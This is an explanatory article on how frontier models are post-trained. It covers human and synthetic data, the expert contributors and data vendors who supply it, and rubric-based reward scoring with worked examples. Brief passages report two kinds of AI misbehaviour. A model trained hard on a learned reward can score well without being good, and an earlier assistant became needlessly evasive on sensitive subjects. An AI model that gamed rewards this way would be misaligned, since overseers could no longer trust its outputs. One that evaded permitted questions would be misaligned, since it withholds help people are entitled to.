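# Expert-written training data and the mixed human and synthetic data pipeline for frontier AI models

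## Background: post-training, human data and synthetic data

A large language model is trained in two stages. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of web pages and other writing. In *post-training*, it learns to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools such as a web browser. Post-training requires examples of good work and a way to tell good work from bad. Developers get both from people and, increasingly, from other models. Many of these people are now *expert contributors*, such as chemists, lawyers, doctors or programmers, who are paid to write, grade or correct training data. Most work through *data vendors* such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit contributors and sell their output to model developers.

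### What pre-training leaves undone

Pre-training teaches a model to predict how a text is likely to continue, and an answer is only one likely continuation of a request. In an example from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It produced more requests of the same kind, such as explaining gravity or evolution to a six-year-old. This was a sensible prediction, since a line like that often appears in a list of similar lines. A post-trained version of the same model began to tell the story of the moon landing.

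Users could often get a pre-trained model to use knowledge it already had by putting a few worked examples before their question. For that reason, OpenAI described post-training in 2022 as a way to "unlock" existing abilities, and noted that it took less than 2% of the computing power and data of pre-training. Post-training has since grown in importance. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 150 studies and system reports, calls it a primary driver of recent progress in reasoning models. The survey also acknowledges that some of the training may only make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. If so, the model needs outside help with problems it could not already solve, which is one reason developers still pay people.

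### Demonstrations, preferences and rewards

InstructGPT was OpenAI's post-trained version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. A screening test measured how sensitive candidates were to the preferences of different groups and how well they spotted harmful output. OpenAI was looking for careful general readers rather than subject specialists.

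The contractors began by writing *demonstrations*, full examples of a good response. Training a model to reproduce demonstrations is called *supervised fine-tuning*. For example, a contractor writes a short, clear account of the moon landing in response to a request for one, and training raises the probability that the model will produce those words when given the same request. The InstructGPT set held about 13,000 prompts. Some came from customers, but contractors had to make up the earliest ones because few people were sending GPT-3 plain instructions at the time.

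Writing is slow, and it is usually easier to recognise a good answer than to compose one. So the contractors also supplied *preference labels*, judgments that one response is better than another: a contractor reads two accounts of the moon landing and marks the second as better. In practice each contractor ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs from a single sitting. OpenAI gathered rankings on some 33,000 prompts and used them to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a response and gives it a score. If responses A and B score $r_A$ and $r_B$, the reward model's predicted chance that a person prefers A is

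$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible.

The score then served as a *reward*, a number used in training to rate each attempt. A clear account of the moon landing might earn 2, and a list of further requests −1. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries tasks, and training makes responses like the highest-scoring ones more likely. This last stage used about 31,000 customer prompts and no new human labels. OpenAI also subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the model drifted far from its fine-tuned starting point, because a model trained hard to maximise a learned score can produce responses that score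 well without being good.

Contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the 40 contractors who both produced its training data and judged its output, Ouyang and colleagues used a separate group who had produced none of the data. That group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Two contractors comparing the same responses agreed on which was better only about 73% of the time.

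### Models take over the routine work

During InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, a second model scored the first model's attempts. People had trained the scorer but did not read the attempts themselves. In December 2022, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Anthropic, went much further and aimed to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harm. The researchers replaced those labels with roughly ten principles written in ordinary English.

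The procedure has two halves. In the first, a model answers a harmful request, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It is then told to criticise its answer against one of the principles, and then to rewrite the answer accordingly. After several rounds, the final rewrite becomes a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. In the second half, the model produces two responses to a request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human preference labels in training the reward model.

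Anthropic turned to AI feedback partly because of a fault in its human data. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, so its earlier assistant had become evasive on sensitive subjects. In the new comparison, crowdworkers preferred the assistant trained with AI feedback to those trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of that margin may come from the instructions, which told crowdworkers to favour the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The process also still relied on people. Crowdworkers had written many of the provocative requests, the starting model had learned helpfulness from human feedback, and the final reward model was still trained on human labels for helpfulness.

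Both halves of the method produce *synthetic data*, which is training data written by a model rather than a person. The rewritten wifi answer is an example. A closely related practice is *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For instance, a laboratory may build a large model it never releases and use its answers to train the smaller model it sells.

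In 2022 most models were too unreliable to produce synthetic training data for every purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on post-training, dates the change to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, which could write answers and judge them consistently. Synthetic datasets then grew quickly. Alpaca, which Stanford researchers released in 2023, held 52,000 prompts and roughly 10 million tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 dataset for training reasoning models, has about 10 billion tokens, a thousandfold increase that nobody would have commissioned from freelancers.

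Lambert describes three outcomes in the shift from human to synthetic data. Models have largely replaced people in writing demonstrations, because they now write better answers than most people can supply at scale, except on the hardest reasoning problems. The outcome for preference labels is less clear. Academic studies find that AI labels work about as well as human ones, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. In evaluation, models do most of the scoring, but people still have to write the tests and establish the correct answers.

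Price explains much of the shift. In 2026, a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while an AI label costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while synthetic preference data has little noise and more bias. Different contractors make different mistakes, and with enough labels many of those mistakes cancel out. But if a model is biased towards long answers, its labels will consistently favour them, and training on more of those labels will reinforce the bias.

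### Why code and mathematics came first

A preference label records what a person or model liked. In *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, Dzieza (2026) reports that by early 2025 the industry was increasingly concerned that training on these labels had produced chatbots that sounded clever but were too unreliable to be useful. Software engineering was the exception, because a computer can test code by running it.

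A *verifier* is any procedure that decides whether an attempt is right. For a programming exercise, it can be a set of tests, and for an arithmetic problem, a short script that compares the last line of the model's answer with an answer key. For formal proofs, proof checkers such as Lean accept or reject each step. Once such a verifier exists, each check takes little compute. A model can make thousands of attempts overnight without human supervision, and training can make it more likely to produce attempts like those that passed.

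Machine checking also has failures. Li and colleagues point out that a rule-based checker can reject a correct answer because it is written in an unexpected form. It can also approve a final result without showing that the solution is robust. Still, the signal is mostly right and almost free, and few other kinds of work have anything comparable.

Work inside software is of intermediate difficulty to check. If a model has to book a meeting in a simulated office calendar, a program can check afterwards whether the meeting is there. Work in law, medicine and finance is harder to check. A well-drafted contract can still expose the client to a risk that surfaces only in a dispute years later. A doctor's advice depends on how much weight to give an ambiguous scan, and on what could happen if the first guess is wrong. A program can check the sums in a financial analysis, but no test can certify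 that the analysis is good.

Li and colleagues sort training data mainly by how it can be checked rather than by subject, which seems the better approach. A medical question such as a drug-dose calculation can have a checkable answer, while some programming questions, such as whether code is easy for another engineer to maintain, require judgment. Developers commonly use a model to make such judgments, but superficial features of an answer can sway it. The usual remedy is to have an expert write a rubric, a weighted list of what a good answer must contain, and have the model judge against it.

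### From general raters to specialists

This need for expert judgment changed who does the work. Matt Fitzpatrick, who runs the data vendor Invisible Technologies, described the industry's early business as "commodity labeling", with workers sorting pictures into cats and dogs. He says in Fast Company Middle East's *How human expertise is quietly powering AI* that the pool of workers now includes far more people with doctorates and master's degrees. The Verge's *Feeding the machine* (2025) attributes most of the recent improvements in AI models to new training techniques that use smaller datasets, tailor-made by experts in fields such as programming and finance.

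The daily work of these people is fairly well documented, largely because Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of them. Some write rubrics, while others grade the rubrics or apply them to a chatbot's answers. Others write the ideal answer to a prompt, or write out every step that led to it as a reasoning trace for a model to imitate. Many look for requests that the current model fails at, since developers sometimes want rubrics only for tasks it cannot yet do. Workers found this harder than it sounds, because a model that can answer advanced physics questions may still recommend changing between two train lines that do not connect. The workers are a good source on the tasks themselves but know much less about what happens to the results, since vendors rarely tell them which company's model they are training.

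Medical experts do much the same work. Alice Chiao, an emergency physician who works through Mercor, told Fast Company that she and her colleagues enter cases that puzzled them in practice, look for where the model fails, and then write the response it should have given, perhaps moving one diagnosis higher on the list. General contributors have not disappeared. Edwin Chen, the head of Surge AI, says models still need steady training on basic problems, and he expects people to remain necessary however good the models become. He sells human data, so his prediction calls for some caution, but it fits Lambert's account, in which people keep working on the hardest problems and wherever someone has to establish the truth.

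### One question through the pipeline

A hypothetical chemistry question, with invented numbers, shows how the parts fit together, though a real item would be much harder. A chemist asks which product mainly forms when 2-bromo-2-methylbutane reacts with potassium tert-butoxide, and supplies the answer, 2-methyl-1-butene. The model makes 32 attempts, and a verifier compares each final answer with hers. Three match and go into the training data as synthetic demonstrations. Such a low *pass rate* (the share of attempts that succeed) suggests a real gap, so the system sends a sample of the 29 failures to a second chemist. If all 32 attempts had succeeded, the model would have had little left to learn, and if all had failed, reinforcement learning would have had no better attempt to move towards. The second chemist first confirms that the answer key is right, since a faulty key would produce the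 same pattern. She then reads the failures and finds the same mistake in nearly all of them. The model applied the textbook rule that this kind of reaction favours the more heavily substituted product, 2-methyl-2-butene, and overlooked that tert-butoxide is a bulky molecule that reaches the more exposed hydrogen atoms more easily. She writes a worked solution that addresses this step. Her solution goes into training as a new demonstration, the question is reused for practice, and a model writes several dozen variants with other starting materials and bases. In the next round, 14 of the 32 attempts at the original question succeed, and the second chemist moves on to a different question.

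## How experts are recruited, tested and assigned

The two chemists in that example would probably never deal with the developer whose model they were correcting. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic finds that its model is weak in chemistry and orders data from a vendor, which then looks for chemists. Sometimes the vendor finds experts through another firm. Dzieza describes a marketing writer, under the pseudonym Katya, who answered a LinkedIn post from an agency, Crossing Hurdles, advertising copywriting work at $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, which eventually gave her work producing training data instead.

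Developers order data in batches. The chemists write until the vendor has enough for a delivery, then stop while the developer trains on the batch and looks at the result. The developer may ask for a slightly different kind of data next, ask for only organic chemists, or go to another vendor. Vendors get little notice of these changes, so they keep far more people on call than they need.

Developers also recruit contractors themselves, as OpenAI did when it screened its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors. In *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models*, Lu (2025) describes a mix of outside platforms, direct contracts with experts, and recruiting partners who approach academics and freelancers. Lu may overstate the role of recruiting partners, because the article appears on the blog of Pin, a recruiting company with an interest in winning AI labs as customers.

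### Where each vendor finds its people

Scale AI was founded in 2016 and built the industry's largest labelling platform, according to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture investor. Scale also sells synthetic data and model evaluation alongside human work. Surge AI, founded in 2020, competes on the quality of its data and has no automated recruiting system like Mercor's. Surge's contributors log in to a separate site, Data Annotation Tech.

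Several of the other vendors began as recruiters. Mercor was founded in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. Turing had been placing software developers since 2018, and it turned to training data after OpenAI hired it to help train models to write code. Micro1 started with an AI interviewer named Zara. These companies already had a quick way to test applicants, which model developers needed. Invisible Technologies takes on more of the work itself, from breaking a job into tasks to checking the finished dataset.

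Handshake's advantage came from the job site for university students that it has run for more than a decade. When it entered the data business in 2025, it often already knew what a person had studied, where, and who had hired them. Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026) reports a claim by Handshake's chief executive, Garrett Lord, that 89% of the experts on its AI projects in the previous month came from its own network. Competitors buy advertisements on TikTok and Instagram to find accountants and engineers.

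### Meta, Scale AI and the movement of customers

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's superintelligence lab. OpenAI and Google then cut ties with Scale. Contrary Research attributes this to doubts about Scale's neutrality. Neutrality matters because anyone who sees a developer's data orders can work out where its model is weak and what it plans to fix next.

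Mercor, Surge and other vendors picked up much of the work. Mercor co-founder Adarsh Hiremath said it was rare for a start-up to see its biggest competitor "torpedoed overnight". Mercor's annualised revenue rose sixfold between February and October 2025. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, since Mercor was already growing by 50% a month in September 2024.

Meta paused its contract with Mercor after Mercor suffered a data breach in March 2026. Sacra's *$1.1B/year Indeed for data labelers* counts this as the second disruption, after the Scale deal, to send business to Handshake. In July, Dina (2026) still described Meta as a lost customer in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

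Sacra regards the service as a commodity whose buyers can easily switch vendors, which seems more accurate than Contrary Research's view. Contrary argues that a vendor learns a developer's standards over hundreds of projects, in a way that rivals cannot easily copy, but the two episodes are evidence against this. According to Sacra, only eight AI laboratories and large cloud companies dominate spending, so one customer's decision can reshape the market.

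### An application to Mercor, step by step

Vendors post listings for lawyers and bankers, but also for chefs, police sergeants and wildlife-conservation scientists, and one listing sought experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor". Mercor pays several hundred dollars for a successful referral, and some people have promoted the company so heavily that several Reddit forums ban any mention of it. Mercor also pursues applicants from scarce professions. According to Mozibox's *My AI Interview Experience for Mercor’s Medical Role* (2025), a doctor who applied "for fun" received an email from a recruiter the next morning and a reminder call that afternoon.

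Applicants upload a résumé and confirm that they are legally allowed to work. People who apply through LinkedIn are first screened on their profile and résumé alone, and Mercor emails the strong matches a link to continue. At this point, the degrees and jobs on the résumé are only the applicant's own claims. Mercor runs a background check on identity, credentials and criminal record after an offer.

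Applicants then have a video interview with an AI system, which Mercor's *AI Interview* describes. It takes about 20 minutes. Katya's interviewer, a male voice named Melvin, asked about specific points in her résumé. Some interviews cover past work in depth, while others test language or reasoning, and applicants may have to share a screen or use a whiteboard. The software produces a transcript and scores the answers for the role. Mercor advises applicants to keep answers short and avoid long silences, because the interviewer may cut in. They can practise as often as they like and retake the real interview up to three times. Only the latest attempt counts, though hiring managers can see how many there were. Mercor's staff then review the interview, according to Fortune (2026).

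Mercor calls the interview its "standard and only" screening method, but Mercor's *Assessments* also describes written forms and task-based tests. In some of these exercises, applicants use a rubric to examine a chatbot's response to a prompt. Applicants can submit most tests only once. Mercor forbids help from AI tools, and it disables copy-and-paste in some tests. Two projects can use the same test but weight the scores differently. Human reviewers may read the answers.

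Mercor keeps test results on file, so a physician who has passed a test of diagnostic reasoning does not have to retake it for the next medical project. Mercor can also show a hiring team people whose scores and availability fit a listing, and the team can make an offer immediately. Some projects start with a paid work trial. Most applications still fail. Katya applied for dozens of jobs and got three, a ratio Dzieza found to be fairly typical.

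After receiving an offer, the contributor proves their identity, passes a background check, signs a confidentiality and intellectual-property agreement, files a tax form and installs time-tracking software. The process can be very fast. Katya received her second offer at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, and her onboarding call was 45 minutes after she signed. On her first project, she had joined a Slack channel where hundreds of people were already working, and other workers reviewed what they wrote.

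How someone becomes one of those reviewers is less clear, and Mercor's index of help pages has no entry on it. Mercor collects endorsements from teammates in weekly surveys and at the end of projects, and it could use them to choose people for promotion.

### Network size and the weekly workforce

Vendors advertise very large networks. In the table below, the total for Handshake comes from Huxiu, Scale AI's from Dzieza, and Mercor's from its chief executive, Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*. The other two come from Contrary Research.

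| Vendor | Reported network | Whom the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake | over 30 million | users of its career network |
| Mercor | over 5 million | "experts" in its network |
| Turing | over 3 million | software developers |
| Surge AI | about 1 million | annotators |
| Scale AI | over 700,000 | graduates, including people with master's degrees and doctorates |

In March 2026 Dzieza put the number of people working for Mercor at around 30,000 a week, about 0.6% of the five million in the network it now advertises. The five million cannot all be "getting paid to train frontier AI models", as Foody's wording implies, because Mercor elsewhere puts its total payments at $4 million a day, which would be 80 cents a day each.

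The same payments can be used to roughly check the smaller number. At the average of $95 an hour that Mercor quotes, $4 million a day pays for about 42,000 hours of work, or 295,000 hours a week. That is just under ten hours a week for each of 30,000 people. Fortune reports that some contractors work ten hours a week and others 40 or more, so the figures fit well with a workforce in the tens of thousands, most of them part-time.

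The gap is so wide mainly because adding another contractor to the list costs a vendor almost nothing. Human recruiters have limited time for interviews, but software can interview everyone who applies. Vendors pay nothing to idle contractors, and a surplus makes it likely that someone with a rare specialism will be available when a developer asks. Applicants are also plentiful. In August 2025 Handshake had over 16% fewer job postings than a year earlier, and each attracted 26% more applications.

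The networks' membership totals can't be added together, because many people sign up with several vendors while they wait for work. Handshake's total of 30 million is the least informative, because most of its users joined to find a job and may never have considered AI training. As recently as January, Handshake (2026) advertised 18 million students and alumni, so part of the increase may come from a change in whom it counts.

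A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that 80% of its contractors were in the United States. Contrary Research names India as Mercor's largest source of talent. Both claims could be true if most applicants are in India but most of the people who get work are in the United States.

Handshake has also begun to offer an alternative to gig contracts. It employs about 800 experts full time, according to *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (Z Finance, 2026). It has also advertised for recruiters to find "fellows, contractors, and full-time experts" in law, medicine and finance. A vendor has to pay salaried experts even when there is little work, so the arrangement makes sense only where the vendor expects steady demand. But it keeps people who already know a project's standards, so the vendor doesn't have to train a new group after every pause. Handshake's full-time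 group is still small compared with the tens of thousands of experts who work by the project at Mercor.

### Does the screening predict good data?

A credential shows that someone got through demanding selection and training. It is weaker evidence that they can write a usable rubric or find a question that a model gets wrong, because few degrees teach either skill. This is true even when Handshake's records make the credential easier to trust.

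An interview measures how well people can explain what they know. Follow-up questions probably catch applicants who have only memorised a field's vocabulary. But a short conversation also favours fluent speakers, and an interviewer that interrupts pauses may put careful thinkers at a disadvantage. Retakes make the score even less reliable, since a third attempt partly measures familiarity with the format.

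Work samples are the tests that most resemble the job. A doctor might mark a chatbot's diagnosis against a rubric, for example, which is work Mercor would pay her to do. The sample is only useful if she does it unaided, and employees of data vendors told Dzieza that they constantly struggle to keep out AI-written work.

In some fields it is unclear what the test should measure. In the Conversations with Tyler episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Tyler Cowen asked Foody how he could recognise a good or great poet. Foody conceded that this was much of the difficulty. He wanted exceptional people to agree to some degree, but not too much, that the others were doing good work.

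Mercor's published information about its screening consists mostly of descriptions and applicant counts. The company calls its AI interview consistent, fair and scalable, and had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025. Its help pages on interviews and assessments don't include a figure for how well scores predict the quality of later work. Contrary Research argues that Mercor's matching improves as it learns which contributors produce reliable labels. This is plausible, but Contrary Research gives no measurements to support it, though Mercor should have the records to test it.

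Those records would also be easy to misread. A vendor sees the work only of people it accepted, nearly all of whom scored well, and any test looks weaker within a narrow band of scores. Suppose that, among all applicants, interview scores have a correlation of $r = 0.5$ with data quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The vendor hires the top tenth. If $u$ is the spread of scores among the people hired, as a fraction of the spread among all applicants, the correlation within the hired group is

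$$r_{\text{hired}} = \frac{r\,u}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

For scores that follow a bell curve, $u$ is about 0.41, and the correlation falls to 0.23. These numbers are invented, but a vendor that saw only the lower correlation could wrongly conclude that a useful interview was almost worthless. To measure how well the interview predicts work quality, the vendor would have to accept some low scorers at random and have reviewers grade everyone's work without seeing the scores. It could use the same study to check whether people who speak hesitantly but write excellent data are marked down in the interview.

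Even a well-validated test could only partly predict the quality of an expert's work, which also depends on the project. One retail expert who had passed Mercor's screening turned to chatbots for help after her managers cut the time for each task from eight hours to three and a half.

### China and less common languages

Chinese developers began recruiting experts later. Z Finance says this is because many of them relied for two years on distillation, which was cheap and required no network of experts. When they began to need specialists in 2026, much of the available labour was in labelling centres that had developed to serve the self-driving car industry.

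Z Finance describes an order in which a Beijing developer paid 50 yuan each for 100,000 legal, medical and programming items. The main contractor passed the work to firms in regional data parks, which passed it to campus agents and the organisers of chat groups for part-time workers. Students in college dormitories eventually did it for 1.5 to 3 yuan an item, which was too little to hire a lawyer or a doctor.

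Some Chinese developers have their own staff work on training data. At DeepSeek, about nine in ten researchers reportedly do so. The leaders of ByteDance's video team did data work themselves, and an industry insider told Z Finance that a top employee earning 100,000 yuan a month is much better at it than one earning 30,000. Language-model teams at the large internet companies have found this hard to copy, because promotions tend to go to people who publish papers or design new architectures. When developers buy data from outside suppliers, personal connections matter a great deal, because a supplier who hears early that a developer will want medical data, for instance, can spend an extra two weeks finding experts and preparing samples.

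EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling companies. Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to win more clients there, including Chinese developers. Куликова writes in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of micro1 and Scale AI have criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

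Mercor interviews applicants in English by default, but offers some interviews in other languages for work in those languages. An applicant can take a separate interview in a second language and keep the first result. This helps a nurse who speaks excellent Yoruba but hesitant English, provided the AI interviewer can understand her. Developers often order data in a language because their models handle it badly, and an automated interviewer is likely to have the same weakness.

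## What experts write: worked solutions, problems, scoring rubrics and practice environments

Contributors who pass screening mostly write worked solutions, problems with checkable answers, scoring rubrics or practice environments. On Conversations with Tyler, Foody distinguished between examples that a model learns from directly, such as worked solutions, and ways of measuring success, such as rubrics and unit tests. He considers the measures more valuable because a model can attempt the same task many times and learn from each score.

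### Worked solutions

Suppose a physicist is asked whether a satellite in a circular orbit speeds up or slows down as air drag slowly drains its energy. (This example and the programming one below are invented.) She writes that it speeds up, because a satellite with less energy orbits closer to the Earth. Its speed is $\sqrt{GM/r}$, where $GM$ is a constant and $r$ is the distance from the Earth's centre, so a smaller orbit means a higher speed. She also answers the obvious objection that losing energy should slow the satellite down. As the satellite drops, it loses twice as much potential energy as it gains in kinetic energy, and drag turns the difference into heat.

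She hands over the question, the reasoning and the answer as one demonstration for supervised fine-tuning. Li and colleagues point out that, besides the physics, a written solution can teach the model its author's way of breaking up a problem, expressing doubt and deciding when to stop. They warn against judging solutions by length, since a long explanation may only rationalise an answer its author reached some other way. Small sets of demonstrations have sometimes produced large improvements, but only where the model already had the underlying skill. A demonstration shows only one good way to solve the problem, so the model can't learn from it whether its own approach would have worked.

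### Problems with checkable answers

A programmer might receive an order for short coding tasks with awkward edge cases. In one task she writes, a program must divide a restaurant bill into shares of whole cents that add up to the total and differ by at most one cent. She also writes a correct solution and a set of tests. One test divides 1,000 cents among three people and checks that the shares add up to 1,000, which catches the common mistake of rounding every share to 333. She submits the task, the solution and the tests, but the model sees only the task.

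In reinforcement learning the model makes perhaps 16 attempts, and a computer runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. A widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, calculate how often a group teaches nothing because every attempt earns the same reward. When a model succeeds with probability $p$ and makes $G$ attempts, the chance of identical rewards is $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a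 task the model solves one time in ten, with eight attempts, that is 43%.

A rubric gives a finer scale, which helps because some failed attempts are much closer to success than others.

### Writing a rubric

Foody compares a rubric to the marking scheme a professor writes for an essay. A rubric for a poem might award points for evoking a certain idea and deduct them for saying a certain thing. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes rubric writing at Surge AI. One expert writes a prompt and a reference answer. The rubric's author reads several AI-generated answers, restates what the user wants and why, and then writes 10 to 40 criteria that a judge can mark yes or no.

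The restatement helps prevent an overly literal reading of the request. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish and fluently summarises an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Criteria based only on the request for help would give points for beginners' vocabulary lists.

The author also has to make sure that the judge model applies each criterion as intended. She grades the reference answer by hand and compares her verdicts with the judge's. Then she edits the answer so that a verdict should change, and checks that the judge's does. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The author fixed the criterion by defining alliteration as the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds. A second expert reviews the finished work, and a senior reviewer settles disagreements.

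### Scoring an answer by hand

Each criterion $i$ carries a number of points $w_i$, which is negative if the criterion describes an error. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and 0 if it does not. The score is

$$S = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_i \max(w_i, 0)}\right)\right)$$

The formula divides the points earned by the total of the positive points, then clips the result to the range 0 to 1. Only the lower limit matters in practice, because no answer can earn more than that total. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also divides the points earned by the total of the positive points.

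*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical rubric short enough to score by hand, which GPT-4o wrote from a reference answer. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man should receive in the first four hours if his blood is dangerously acidic, with a base deficit of 40 (a measure of how much alkali the blood lacks). Suppose a model answers, "Base deficit × weight × 0.3 gives 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq. Give about 150 mEq over the first four hours."

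| Criterion, shortened | Points | Applies? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct formula | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | yes | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | no | 0 |
| Shows the calculation of 780 mEq, then the lower dose | 3 | yes | 3 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | no | 0 |
| Says the base deficit indicates severe acidosis | 2 | no | 0 |
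| Fails to mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | yes | −1 |

The answer earns 12 of 22 possible points, a score of 0.55. A second answer also explains that doctors correct only part of the deficit at first because rapid overcorrection is risky. It gains four more points and avoids the penalty, for a total of 17 and a score of 0.77. A third answer gives the formula and recommends all 780 mEq at once. It earns five points and loses one, for a score of 0.18. A strict judge would not give it the three points for the calculation, because that criterion also requires the lower dose. A lenient judge might, which would raise this dangerous answer's score to 0.32.

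In training, the model judge makes the yes-or-no decisions, and a short program adds up the points to produce scores, which serve as rewards. The three answers' rewards average 0.50, and the GRPO formula gives the answers advantages of about +0.19, +1.12 and −1.31. The update makes the careful answer much more likely and the dangerous one much less likely, and no one has to write a perfect answer for the model to copy.

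Another version of the formula, used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), gives points for avoiding each listed error and divides by the total of all points, positive and negative. This keeps the score between 0 and 1 without clipping. With clipping, a bad answer and a much worse one can both score 0, so training doesn't favor the less bad one. But the unclipped version gives even an empty answer points for the errors it doesn't make.

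### HealthBench and training on rubrics

Much of the research on rubrics uses HealthBench, a test of health advice that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop its 5,000 conversations. Mehta and colleagues report 48,562 physician-written criteria, just under ten per conversation. OpenAI built HealthBench to evaluate models, but other researchers soon used part of it for training.

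Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether rubrics could provide the reward in reinforcement learning. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each, working from a reference answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In the most successful version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of adding up points. Training on these ratings produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on ratings from a judge that had no rubric.

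A further experiment trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested the model on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

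The best rubric beat the plain rating by 12 points. But just showing the judge a reference answer gained almost eight of those points, so the rubric added about four.

The poor result for imitation is harder to interpret. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (Skalnes, Price and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers in HealthBench with deliberately bad ones. The physicians' answers scored higher on the physicians' rubrics only about 60% of the time. Physicians may leave many things out of a reply that they would put on a checklist. If so, a model that imitates their replies will score badly on their rubrics even when it has learned to answer as they do.

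In newer work from Surge, Mehta and colleagues used rubrics that experts wrote from scratch to train a model with 4 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts, mostly for business writing, scheduling and similar office work. The share of criteria the model met on unseen prompts rose by 15.5 percentage points, almost to the level of a model about 60 times larger without this training. It also gained 8.4 and 10.1 points on two outside tests of following instructions. Surge sells expert rubrics, but the gains on outside tests are good evidence that the model learned something more general than its training criteria.

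### Can a model write the rubric instead?

In the table above, a model with a reference answer wrote slightly better training rubrics than the physicians, but other comparisons favour experts. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked judges to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs. The better systems were right about 58% of the time with model-written rubrics, and their accuracy was about 27 points higher with human-written ones. Models often missed requirements that the prompt left unstated, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people. However, the researchers chose difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary answers.

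The advantage may also shrink if the rubric changes during training. *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared expert and model-written rubrics as starting points on HealthBench. When the rubrics stayed fixed, the expert ones led to a score of 41.83 and the model-written ones to 38.89. When the model added new criteria as its answers improved, the scores were nearly equal, at 44.64 with the expert rubrics and 45.13 with the model-written ones.

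Skalnes and colleagues compared model-written and physician-written rubrics more directly. They had a model edit its answers to 105 HealthBench questions until each answer met every criterion in a model-written rubric, then scored the edited answers on the physicians' rubrics. Only the rubrics written by Anthropic's Opus 5 significantly improved the scores, and those edited answers met just 11% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had missed. When the model instead rewrote its answers to fail the model-written rubrics, the new answers no longer met 55% to 70% of the physicians' criteria that the originals had met.

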